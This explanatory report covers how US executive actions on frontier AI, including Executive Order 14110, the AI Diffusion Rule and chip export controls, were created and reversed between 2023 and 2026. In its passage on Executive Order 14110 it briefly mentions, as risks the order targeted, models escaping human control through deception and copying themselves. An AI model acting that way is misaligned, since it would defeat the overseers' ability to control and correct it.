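# Reversals of US executive actions on frontier AI in 2025 and what they show about lasting control

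## The legal instruments and what was in force in January 2025

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the computing power that companies use to build them. The United States began to control that computing power in October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China. President Joe Biden's administration added further measures, some in its last week. President Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's main executive order on AI the same day. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce a worldwide licensing rule for chips, two days before companies had to comply with it. It also blocked sales to China of one chip made by Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, in April and agreed to reopen them in July. Some controls later came back in another form.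 How easily officials could drop a control depended largely on the kind of legal instrument behind it.

### From statute to contract

Statutes outrank every other instrument in this history except the Constitution, and once enacted they can be removed only by a court or a later statute. The statutes that matter most here predate frontier AI. They give a power to the president or an agency, set limits on it, and largely leave the holder to decide whether to use it. The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets the president direct industry and demand information from it for national defence. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018 covers goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the chain of command under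 ECRA. The president holds the power over exports but must exercise it mainly through the Commerce Department, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the list of controlled items, requires licences for them and pursues violations. An official who holds a delegated power like this can usually just stop using it, but Congress needs a new statute to take it back.

An executive order is a signed presidential instruction to federal agencies. It has the force of law if it is based on the president's constitutional powers or on authority delegated by Congress. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide written for Congress, describes the usual process, in which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) circulates a draft among agencies, the Justice Department checks its legality, and the president signs it. President John F. Kennedy established that process by executive order in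 1962, but presidents have skipped it without legal consequence. An order does not lapse when the president who signed it leaves office. In 2008, Ed Gillespie, an adviser to George W. Bush, described an executive order as something "that future presidents have to repeal or live with" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*).

A president can revoke any predecessor's order by signing another, for any reason and without consulting Congress. Richards gives the example of an April 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that required federal contractors to post notices telling workers they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked it in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's revocation in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's order in January 2009, each within a month of an inauguration. Congress can also cancel an order that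 rests on delegated authority, or refuse to fund it, but it seldom does, because a president can veto the bill to protect the order or revoke the order without Congress. If Congress writes an order's terms into a statute, as it did with sanctions on Russia, the president must follow the statute's procedure to end them.

An agency rule binds everyone in the class it covers. The agency needs delegated authority to write one, and under the Administrative Procedure Act it must normally publish a proposal and take comments before making or repealing a rule. But section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of ECRA, exempts export-control functions from most of that act, including its comment procedure and its chapter on judicial review. BIS often uses an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the public has commented. Export rules are still subject to the Congressional Review Act,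 which requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it takes effect, and gives Congress 60 days to disapprove it by a special procedure. A draft rule has no binding force, and in March 2026 Commerce withdrew one that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

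A licence decision, made under the rule, settles whether a particular export may go ahead. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) registers the exporter's application and decides it within set time limits, usually after other departments have reviewed it. BIS can later suspend or revoke the licence without notice. Much depends on the presumption officials start with. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau. This kept the licence requirement but gave applications a realistic chance of approval.

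Commerce can also privately send a company an "is-informed" letter, telling it that it now needs a licence for a named product, customer or destination. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) traces this power to ECRA, which allows such letters for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, and notes that Commerce has used them fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The item need not already be on a control list, and a competitor may receive no letter, as an export lawyer complained in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). Commerce sometimes sends letters before it issues a public rule, as it did to chip companies in 2022, shortly before the October controls. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told lawmakers in July 2026 that the process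 for these letters differs from the process for licences, S&P Global reported.

The Commerce Department can withdraw a letter as quietly as it sent it. In June 2026 it restricted two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A second letter two weeks later restored access to Mythos 5 for selected organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that the restrictions ended on 30 June, eighteen days after they began.

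A government contract binds only the agency and the company that sign it, and neither can rewrite it alone. But standard federal procurement clauses let the government end a contract for its own convenience. The company can then claim payment for the work it has done, but not the profit it expected from the remaining work.

### Why government reached for chips and compute

A finished AI model is hard to control because its weights, the numbers learned in training that make it work, can be copied like any other file. The chips used for training are easier to control because they are physical goods, few companies can make the best ones, and a licensing office can stop shipments across borders.

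Rules can also use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when no one yet knows what the model can do. Executive Order 14110, Biden's main order on AI, set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would perform 10^19 operations a second in total. At full speed, it would reach the threshold in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Real training runs fall well short of full speed and would take longer.

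Export rules use chip performance as their measure, rather than the size of a training run. Total processing performance (TPP) is roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second has a TPP of about 8,000. The most recent chip rule sets a threshold of 12 million TPP for a data centre serving Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A data centre would reach that threshold with 1,500 such chips.

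The official reasons have changed little from one president to the next. Becher, in *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*, describes the aim of the 2022 controls as keeping advanced processors from the Chinese military and surveillance agencies. Four years later Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justified new limits by the use of advanced models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. (The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", the term that a Trump executive order substituted for it.)

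Compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Becher cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model came close to frontier performance on chips weaker than the best American ones because its design and training were more efficient. But Jay Dawani, a software executive whom Becher interviewed, estimated that about 75 percent of the chips used for AI training in Chinese data centres still ran on Nvidia's software platform. By that estimate, China still relied heavily on the American supplier despite such gains in efficiency.

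### In force or pending on 20 January 2025

No federal statute placed duties on frontier AI developers as such. The main measures all came from the executive branch:

- Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, used the DPA to make developers report to the government on their largest training runs.
- A rule that BIS had proposed in September 2024 would have put that reporting on a regular schedule, but BIS had not made it final.
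- Two OMB memoranda, M-24-10 and M-24-18, told federal agencies how to use and buy AI.
- The chip controls of October 2022, which BIS widened in October 2023, required licences to sell advanced chips to China, and Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to stay within their limits.
- The AI Diffusion Rule, an interim final rule that extended licensing worldwide and to the weights of the most advanced models, had been in legal effect for a week, although companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May.
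- The Foundry Due Diligence Rule, also from that January, made chip manufacturers presume that certain advanced chips were controlled data-centre chips unless they could show otherwise.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 that day through *Executive Order 14148* (White House, 2025), which also revoked many of Biden's other orders. The revocation did not by itself cancel what agencies had done under the old order, so a further order (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review all of those actions, to suspend, revise or rescind the ones that conflicted with the new policy, and to revise the two OMB memoranda within 60 days.

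### Four questions about durability

Durability is how long a control stays in force and officials keep applying it after those in power would prefer to drop it. We can compare an executive order with other instruments, such as a licence or a contract, by asking four questions about each.

1. Who can undo the control? The signature on a document is only a first guide. BIS issued the chip rule of November 2026, but Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes its writing and direction to the Treasury and the National Security Council.
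2. By what procedure? It may take a signature, a published rule, a vote in Congress or a private letter.
3. How fast? The count runs from the announcement to the day the control stops working in practice, and separately to the day it loses legal force.
4. What remains afterwards? The November 2026 rule repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule but, as Morrison Foerster point out, kept one of its licence exceptions and the worldwide reach of an existing rule on chips made abroad with American technology.

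An agency can stop applying a rule long before it repeals it, so the two dates in the question about speed can be far apart. Formal repeal removes the rule from the law, and a later government that wants the control back must issue it again. Non-enforcement is an announced decision not to apply a rule or statute that is still legally in force, and in principle the agency can resume enforcement by giving its staff new instructions. Commerce told its staff in May 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and repealed it in November 2026. The rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations for the eighteen months in between. Morrison Foerster says it was unclear during that period which provisions still counted, since some of them restated older BIS guidance.

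Every agency chooses which violations to pursue first. To distinguish this from setting a rule aside, GAO asked whether the underlying duties still operated. When the Education Department gave student borrowers a twelve-month reprieve from the usual penalties, payments stayed due and interest kept accruing, so GAO treated the reprieve as a matter of timing. Commerce's non-enforcement announcement, by contrast, covered every company and every requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule. GAO found that the planned repeal was not yet a final action, but that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress before it could take effect.

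### Timeline, October 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2023 | BIS widens its 2022 controls on chip sales to China | Becher |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Federal Register |
| 13 January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule takes legal effect | GAO |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | White House |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump orders a review of all actions taken under Executive Order 14110 | Federal Register |
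| April 2025 | The administration halts sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Becher |
| 13 May 2025 | Commerce announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | GAO |
| 15 May 2025 | The rule's main compliance date passes | GAO |
| July 2025 | The administration says it will license sales of the H20 and of AMD's MI308 chip to China | Becher |
| August 2025 | Nvidia and AMD agree to give the government 15 percent of revenue from those sales | Becher |
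| September 2025 | China's internet regulator bars domestic technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips | Becher |
| December 2025 | Trump approves sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 chip to China | Becher |
| January 2026 | Trump imposes a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips that pass through the United States on their way abroad | Becher |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS publishes its move to case-by-case review for certain chip exports to China and Macau | Bureau of Industry and Security |
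| January 2026 | A House committee passes the AI Overwatch Act, a bill on chip export licences | Becher |
| February 2026 | The Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, designates Anthropic a supply chain risk | Just Security |
| 13 March 2026 | Commerce withdraws its draft rule on worldwide chip permits | Bloomberg Government |
| 12 May 2026 | GAO decides that the non-enforcement announcement of May 2025 was itself a rule | GAO |
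| May 2026 | Commerce clears about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200 | Becher |
| 12 June 2026 | Anthropic disables Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a government order to cut off foreign nationals | Just Security |
| 26 June 2026 | Commerce drops the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for listed organisations | Axios |
| 30 June 2026 | Commerce lifts the export restrictions on both models | Miller |
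| 19 November 2026 | A BIS rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and restricts remote access to advanced chips | Bureau of Industry and Security |

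## Executive Order 14110: reporting duties created and ended by signature

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the US government which very large AI models they planned to train, how they protected those models and how the models performed in safety tests. During the 448 days the order was in force, the Commerce Department collected information through a survey and proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports, which never took effect.

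### What companies had to report

Most of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave tasks to federal agencies. Section 4.2 contained the duties on AI developers. It gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring information from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown an intent to develop one. The order defined this as a model that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, works across many contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples were helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards to keep users from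 using those abilities.

These companies owed the government continuing information on:

- their current and planned training, including the physical and digital security around it;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them from theft;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or cause harm, and what the company had done in response.

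The order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to write guidance for the tests. Until NIST did so, companies had to report the results of any tests they had conducted on whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain, found and exploited software flaws, influenced real or virtual events, or could copy itself. This interim rule did not require companies to run any tests.

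A separate duty applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, a set of linked machines powerful enough to train such models. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power, even if they never trained a model themselves.

Section 4.2 also directed Commerce to propose regulations that would require American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines, and to make sure that foreign resellers checked their own customers' identities. For this part Biden relied on emergency economic powers and an existing national emergency over malicious cyber activity, as he explained in a message to Congress printed as *House Document 118-75*.

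### The thresholds in chips and days

Biden also set numerical thresholds for reporting, which applied until Commerce wrote its own. The duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. It also covered computing clusters whose machines were in a single data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second.

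A cluster exactly at that last limit would have 100,000 chips if each chip could perform 10^15 operations a second. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, or 4 × 10^19 operations a second in total, the cluster would reach 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, about 29 days. A company with only 10,000 of the same chips would need about 290 days, and would have to report the training run but not the cluster.

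The biological threshold was a thousand times lower. On the same assumptions, a training run on 100 chips would cross it in 29 days, so it could apply to a small company or a university laboratory.

The general threshold was meant for very few developers. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compared it with the European Union's lower threshold of 10^25 operations. He thought very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but many had spent more than $10 million. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected.

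### A defence production law as the legal basis

The reporting duties rested on section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA). It lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as the president considers necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the act. This power expressly includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. A 2012 executive order delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS regularly uses it to survey industries, usually about employment, supply chains, finances and production.

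In its proposed rule of September 2024, BIS argued for applying the power to AI. Makers of military aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI models, it said, and it expected more capable models to improve their products further. The government therefore needed to know how many American companies could build such models, whether the models were reliable enough for uses in which a failure could kill people, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. It also had to prepare the defence industry for adversaries who used similar models to develop weapons.

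Critics objected that Biden had stretched a law about military supply to cover the oversight of commercial software. The text of section 705 gives them some support, because it ties the collection of information to administering the act, which is mainly about production. Whether a chatbot can copy itself has little to do with factory capacity. Officials also described the purpose more broadly than the statute did, in terms that sound more like product regulation than an industrial survey. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, told an interviewer that the government wanted to know that AI systems were safe before their public release and that "companies need to meet that bar" (Carrier Management, 2024).

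The best reply is that section 4.2 only required reporting. It set no safety standard and gave no official the power to delay a release, whatever Buchanan's remark implied. The statute lets the president decide whether information is needed and lists industry studies as one use of the power. BIS could reasonably argue that a military buyer needs to know whether a model is reliable and secure. Its case was weaker for a permanent reporting duty than for a single study, although BIS argued that the technology was changing too fast for one survey to stay accurate. Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on the question.

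Section 705 did not oblige Biden's successor to go on asking, and Congress has to renew the DPA's powers periodically.

### The survey and the proposed quarterly reports

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, BIS issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop models covered by the order. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the plan at a Stanford University event, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024).

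The September proposal would have made this survey quarterly. Each quarter, a company would have emailed BIS about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any cluster above the limit, that it planned in the next six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to respond to any further request for clarification. A company with nothing left to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

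BIS also proposed raising the network speed threshold in the cluster definition from 100 to 300 gigabits a second and dropping the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. Dropping that condition would have made it harder to avoid reporting by splitting a cluster between sites. Developers would have had to count each multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Counting the pair as one would halve a training run's total. BIS planned a separate survey for biological models.

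The expected burden was small. BIS estimated 5,000 hours of work a year across all new respondents, and thought that between zero and 15 companies, all of them large technology companies, exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. Some public comments criticised the rule's design. For example, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objected to the rule's reliance on computing thresholds.

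The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. BIS did not issue a final rule before Biden left office, and after the revocation it had no instruction to finish one.

### Did anyone report, and did any model cross the threshold?

Companies did report. BIS wrote in its proposal that it had collected the information through the January survey, and referred to companies that had completed the survey. A month later, the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) reported that developers of the most powerful systems had notified the department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large clusters.

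Neither document names a company or gives the number of reports. Section 705 treats survey answers as confidential business information, and the government may publish them only if the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defence. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how complete the answers were or whether officials acted on them.

Probably no released model crossed the general threshold while the order was in force. BIS wrote in September 2024 that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". This is compatible with the reports, because companies also had to disclose planned training and existing clusters. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute from public information, found that Grok-3 was the first model above 10^26 operations. Elon Musk's xAI released it in February 2025, the month after Trump revoked the order. Some of the training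 probably took place while the order still applied, in which case xAI should have reported its plans.

These are estimates, and some are very uncertain. For Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from later in 2025, Epoch AI gives a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 operations, which spans the threshold. Still, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Biden had set the threshold for the next generation of models, and the reporting duty ended just as those models began to appear.

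### What the revocation ended and what it left

On his first day, Trump rescinded 78 presidential orders and memoranda in an order that did not single out AI. That count comes from a later order of his, which Ballotpedia reproduces in *Executive Order: Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*.

The revocation immediately ended the president's instruction to collect reports and the thresholds that determined who owed them. Commerce had used a survey and had not finished its regulation, so there was no reporting rule to repeal. If BIS had made the quarterly rule final, it might have survived the revocation, because the proposal cited not only Biden's order but also the DPA and the 2012 delegation, which Trump left in place. BIS would then have had to repeal the rule or announce that it would not enforce it. The DPA power also remained, so Trump's officials could have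 sent AI developers a new survey at any time.

Other parts of Biden's policy, such as the two OMB memoranda, needed separate action. The order of 23 January 2025, published in the Federal Register, assigned the review of existing measures to Trump's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser. Agencies could undo a conflicting measure only as far as existing law allowed. If an agency could not undo a measure immediately, officials had to offer every exemption the measure permitted.

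The AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, survived the revocation. According to NIST, where the institute is based, the government set it up following Biden's order. But it had its own staff and a place within a permanent agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that it has since completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models, under voluntary agreements with the companies. The government lost its compulsory reports but could still test models when developers agreed.

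### How long executive orders usually last

In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Sharece Thrower (2017) examined the executive orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She used survival analysis, which estimates how the risk of an event, here revocation, changes over time. She found support for her theory that this risk depends on both fixed features of an order and the political climate in each later year. In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, Thrower summarises one of the results, that orders issued during conflict with Congress last longer. She attributes this to higher quality and broader agreement.

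Two other political scientists, Kenneth Lowande and Michael Poznansky, later repeated the analysis with corrected data in *Executive Action that Lasts*. They found that the original study had missed 20 revocations and credited 65 to the wrong president. A single order by Ronald Reagan in 1986 accounted for about 23 percent of the revocations in the original data, and the White House said at the time that the cancelled orders were obsolete or inactive. After the corrections, the original models gave broadly similar results, but adding or removing control variables could change the estimated effect of most political conditions from positive to negative. The most stable finding was that presidents tend to revoke the orders of predecessors with whom they disagree.

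Presidents had revoked only about 1,600 of the roughly 6,500 orders in Lowande and Poznansky's data, which run to January 2021. They also separated orders that directly move, release or assign government property or staff from orders that set rules or delegate tasks. A later president can cancel an order of the first kind but may be unable to undo its effects, as when the government has already sold land. Presidents had revoked 21 percent of orders of the first kind and 30 percent of the second.

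Biden issued Executive Order 14110 when Republicans controlled the House of Representatives and Democrats the Senate, a condition that Thrower's work associates with longer-lasting orders. But his successor came from the opposing party, and the order's reporting system depended on continuing instructions, which both suggest a shorter life. The survival of the AI Safety Institute also fits the distinction between rules and staff, although one case cannot confirm it.

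The political conditions in January 2025 also made revocation easier. *Between Two Fires*, a follow-up study of orders that presidents amended or revoked between 1955 and 2013, finds that presidents change fewer orders when they face a hostile or united Congress and high public disapproval. Trump had a Republican majority in both houses. The study also shows that the scale of his action was unusual. Barack Obama revoked nine of George W. Bush's orders in his first year, 2009, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's on taking office in 2017. The 78 documents Trump revoked in January 2025 include memoranda as well as orders, so the comparison is inexact, but the difference is still large.

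*Persistent Unilateral Action*, a theoretical study, argues that executive orders can be hard to reverse. In its model, an order can strengthen a weak interest group, which then softens opposition to the policy and helps it last. The reporting duties were unlikely to start this process because they imposed work on a handful of wealthy companies, while any benefit was spread across the whole public. The confidentiality rules also prevented outside groups from using the reports.

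### Voluntary review in June 2026

On 2 June 2026, just over sixteen months after the revocation, Trump signed an order that brought back federal review of frontier models in a different form. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified method for measuring how well AI models carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

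The same departments had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order requires the government to protect the company's secrets and intellectual property during this access.

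Nextgov/FCW saw an earlier outline of the order that gave the government 90 days to assess a model, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The final order is more favourable to industry because it shortens that period and bans the use of the framework for licensing.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Executive Order 14110. But the duties on developers are very different.

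| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's role | Must report | May take part |
| Which models | Above a published threshold of training compute | Above a classified threshold of cyber capability |
| Who sets the threshold | The president at first, then Commerce | The director of the NSA |
| What the government gets | Training plans, security measures and test results | Access to the model itself |
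| When | During planning and training, and afterwards | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Main risks | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Large computing clusters | Owners must report them | No duty |

Officials can learn more from access to a model than from a written report, because they can run their own tests. A capability threshold also avoids a weakness of the 2023 order, which could miss a dangerous model that needed relatively little computing power to train. But the new system gives the government no right to learn about a model whose developer doesn't take part. It also applies much later in a model's development than Biden's order, which covered training that a company was still planning. Developers had already been giving CAISI access to unreleased models voluntarily, so the new order changed less for them than Scientific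 American suggested when it called the order a fundamental shift from the administration's hands-off approach.

The new order does not rule out compulsory controls under other laws. Its licensing clause states only that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or approval for new models. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to restrict Anthropic's two models.

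## The AI Diffusion Rule: dropped by press release in 2025, repealed in 2026

Until January 2025, American controls on advanced chips applied mainly to China and other countries of concern. In its last full week, the Biden administration extended them worldwide through an interim final rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration never enforced the rule's new requirements and repealed most of them in November 2026.

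The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country. It relaxed or tightened that requirement depending on where the buyer and its parent company were based and how many chips the buyer wanted.

### Three tiers of countries

BIS sorted the world into three groups, which commentators called tiers:

- The top tier was the United States and 18 allies. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Norway and ten members of the European Union (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Sweden, Denmark and Finland). The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies based in the top tier could generally buy chips without a licence. They first had to certify that they would not pass the chips on to companies from outside the group, or rent them out to such companies for training frontier models.
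- The middle tier was most of the world, including India, Israel, Singapore and 17 of the 27 members of the European Union. Buyers there needed a licence for large orders, and each country had a quota.
- The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS kept its existing restrictions on them and presumed that it would deny licences.

Licensing depended on where the parent company was headquartered as well as on the destination, so a Chinese company's data centre in Germany still faced a presumption of denial.

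### The quotas in H100 chips

For 2025 to 2027, each middle-tier country had a quota of 790,000,000 TPP, the export rules' measure of chip performance. Nvidia's H100, then a standard chip for training AI models, performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, and the quota comes to 790,000,000 ÷ 15,832, or about 49,900 chips. A fact sheet, the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), rounded this to 50,000. The same division converts the rule's other limits:

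| Limit | TPP | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer's purchases in a year without a licence | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Country quota, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| Country quota after an agreement with the US government | 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 |
| One nationally approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| The same company in 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 319,900 |

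BIS planned to add up the TPP on every licence it granted for a country from 2025. Applicants had to attach a purchase order, so nobody could reserve part of a quota without a real sale. BIS would presume approval until the country reached its quota and deny applications after that.

BIS said the quota would let middle-tier countries develop any model short of the frontier. Measured against the threshold at which BIS began to control a model's weights, 10^26 operations, the quota allowed more than that. A single cluster of all 50,000 chips, each running at 40 percent of its peak speed of about 10^15 sixteen-bit operations a second, would reach the threshold in about 58 days. The quota would hold a country back only if its chips were spread among several buyers, or if leading developers moved on to much larger clusters, as BIS expected.

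### Exceptions and trusted data centres

Small buyers could avoid the quota. An exception for low processing performance let a buyer outside the bottom tier import up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these did not count towards the country's quota. The White House said the overwhelming majority of orders were below this limit, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations. Another exception covered private companies that develop, manufacture or store chips, so that the rule would not interrupt supply chains through countries like Malaysia.

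Large buyers could apply for approval as a "validated end user", which replaced individual licences with a standing permission. Companies based in the top tier could seek universal status, which let them build data centres anywhere outside the bottom tier. They could place at most 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the top tier, and at most 7 percent in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. An American company with a million H100s could have put up to 250,000 in middle-tier countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one. Since these chips did not count towards country quotas, a single American cloud provider could have had more computing power in a middle-tier country than all the local buyers sharing that country's quota.

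Other companies from outside the bottom tier could apply for national status, one country at a time. Their limits rose every quarter until 2027. BIS set these limits about a year behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need.

Both kinds of approval carried strict conditions, listed in full in AGORA's archived copy of the regulation, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). Data centres had to meet the security standard that the US government sets for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data. Their main server areas could have no windows, and they needed either a round-the-clock patrol or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time. Operators had to screen staff for links to the Chinese state, stop using advanced Chinese chips, and report twice a year on where their own chips were. They also needed permission to train a frontier model outside the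 top tier.

### The first control on model weights

The rule created a new entry on the control list, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more. BIS said that controlling chips was not enough, because a terrorist group that stole an advanced model's weights could keep the model's full abilities permanently, copy them anywhere and more easily remove the developer's safeguards. BIS's default was therefore to deny licences to companies based outside the top tier. Companies based in the top tier could hold weights abroad without a licence, including in middle-tier countries if the facility met the security conditions.

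The control had two large exclusions. It did not apply to published weights, because BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. It also did not apply to closed models trained with less computing power than a developer would need to match the best open model, since nobody would need to steal a model weaker than one they could download. This threshold would rise as open models improved. Customers could still use any model over the internet, because the rule restricted only where the weights went.

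BIS extended the control to weights produced abroad if the developer had trained them on chips subject to US rules. It also warned American cloud providers to be suspicious when the US subsidiary of a company from outside the top tier rented chips to train such a model, because the subsidiary might send the weights to its parent. BIS did not enforce either measure.

### Arguments for and against the rule

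The Biden administration defended the rule mainly as a way to stop smuggling. BIS pointed to public reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where exports needed no licence. If BIS added those countries to its list one at a time, buyers could move to another. A worldwide licence requirement, it argued, would close that route and show officials where large clusters were. The White House also had a commercial aim, to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". Governments and companies that accepted American security conditions would get more chips, and the most advanced training would stay in the United States and allied countries.

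Nvidia opposed the rule from the day it was announced, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). American partners and allies also protested, according to Morrison Foerster. Trump's Commerce Department took up both complaints. The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes a statement in which the department called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one. The department also objected that the rule harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status", the risk-intelligence company Kharon reported.

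The complaint about status is understandable, since Poland and Portugal are American allies in NATO but received the same quota as countries with no such ties, while Germany and Spain had no quota. BIS said it had exempted countries with good safeguards against diversion and an industry likely to use AI in the allies' common interest, but it published no scores that a country could use to contest its place. The complaint about complexity also has some basis, since the rule filled 41 pages of the Federal Register and amended ten parts of the export regulations. BIS expected only about 800 additional submissions from exporters, but that figure excludes sales that companies might lose or delay.

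Later events support the Biden administration's concern about smuggling more than its remedy. In November 2026 the Trump administration itself cited the risk of diversion when it required licences for five more countries, but it did not return to a worldwide system.

### From press release to repeal

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, two days before its publication in the Federal Register. Companies could use some of the new exceptions immediately, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), but had until 15 May, 120 days after publication, to comply with the new requirements. The most demanding security conditions for data centres were due to take effect in January 2026.

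Public comments were also due on 15 May, and BIS (2025) lists 67 of them in its official record of the rule. On 13 May, two days before the deadline, Commerce posted a press release saying that it had instructed enforcement staff not to apply the rule and would replace it. GAO later noticed that Commerce had issued two versions of the release. On the web page, Commerce "announced" a rescission, while in a PDF dated the day before, it said it had "initiated" one. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun the repeal process.

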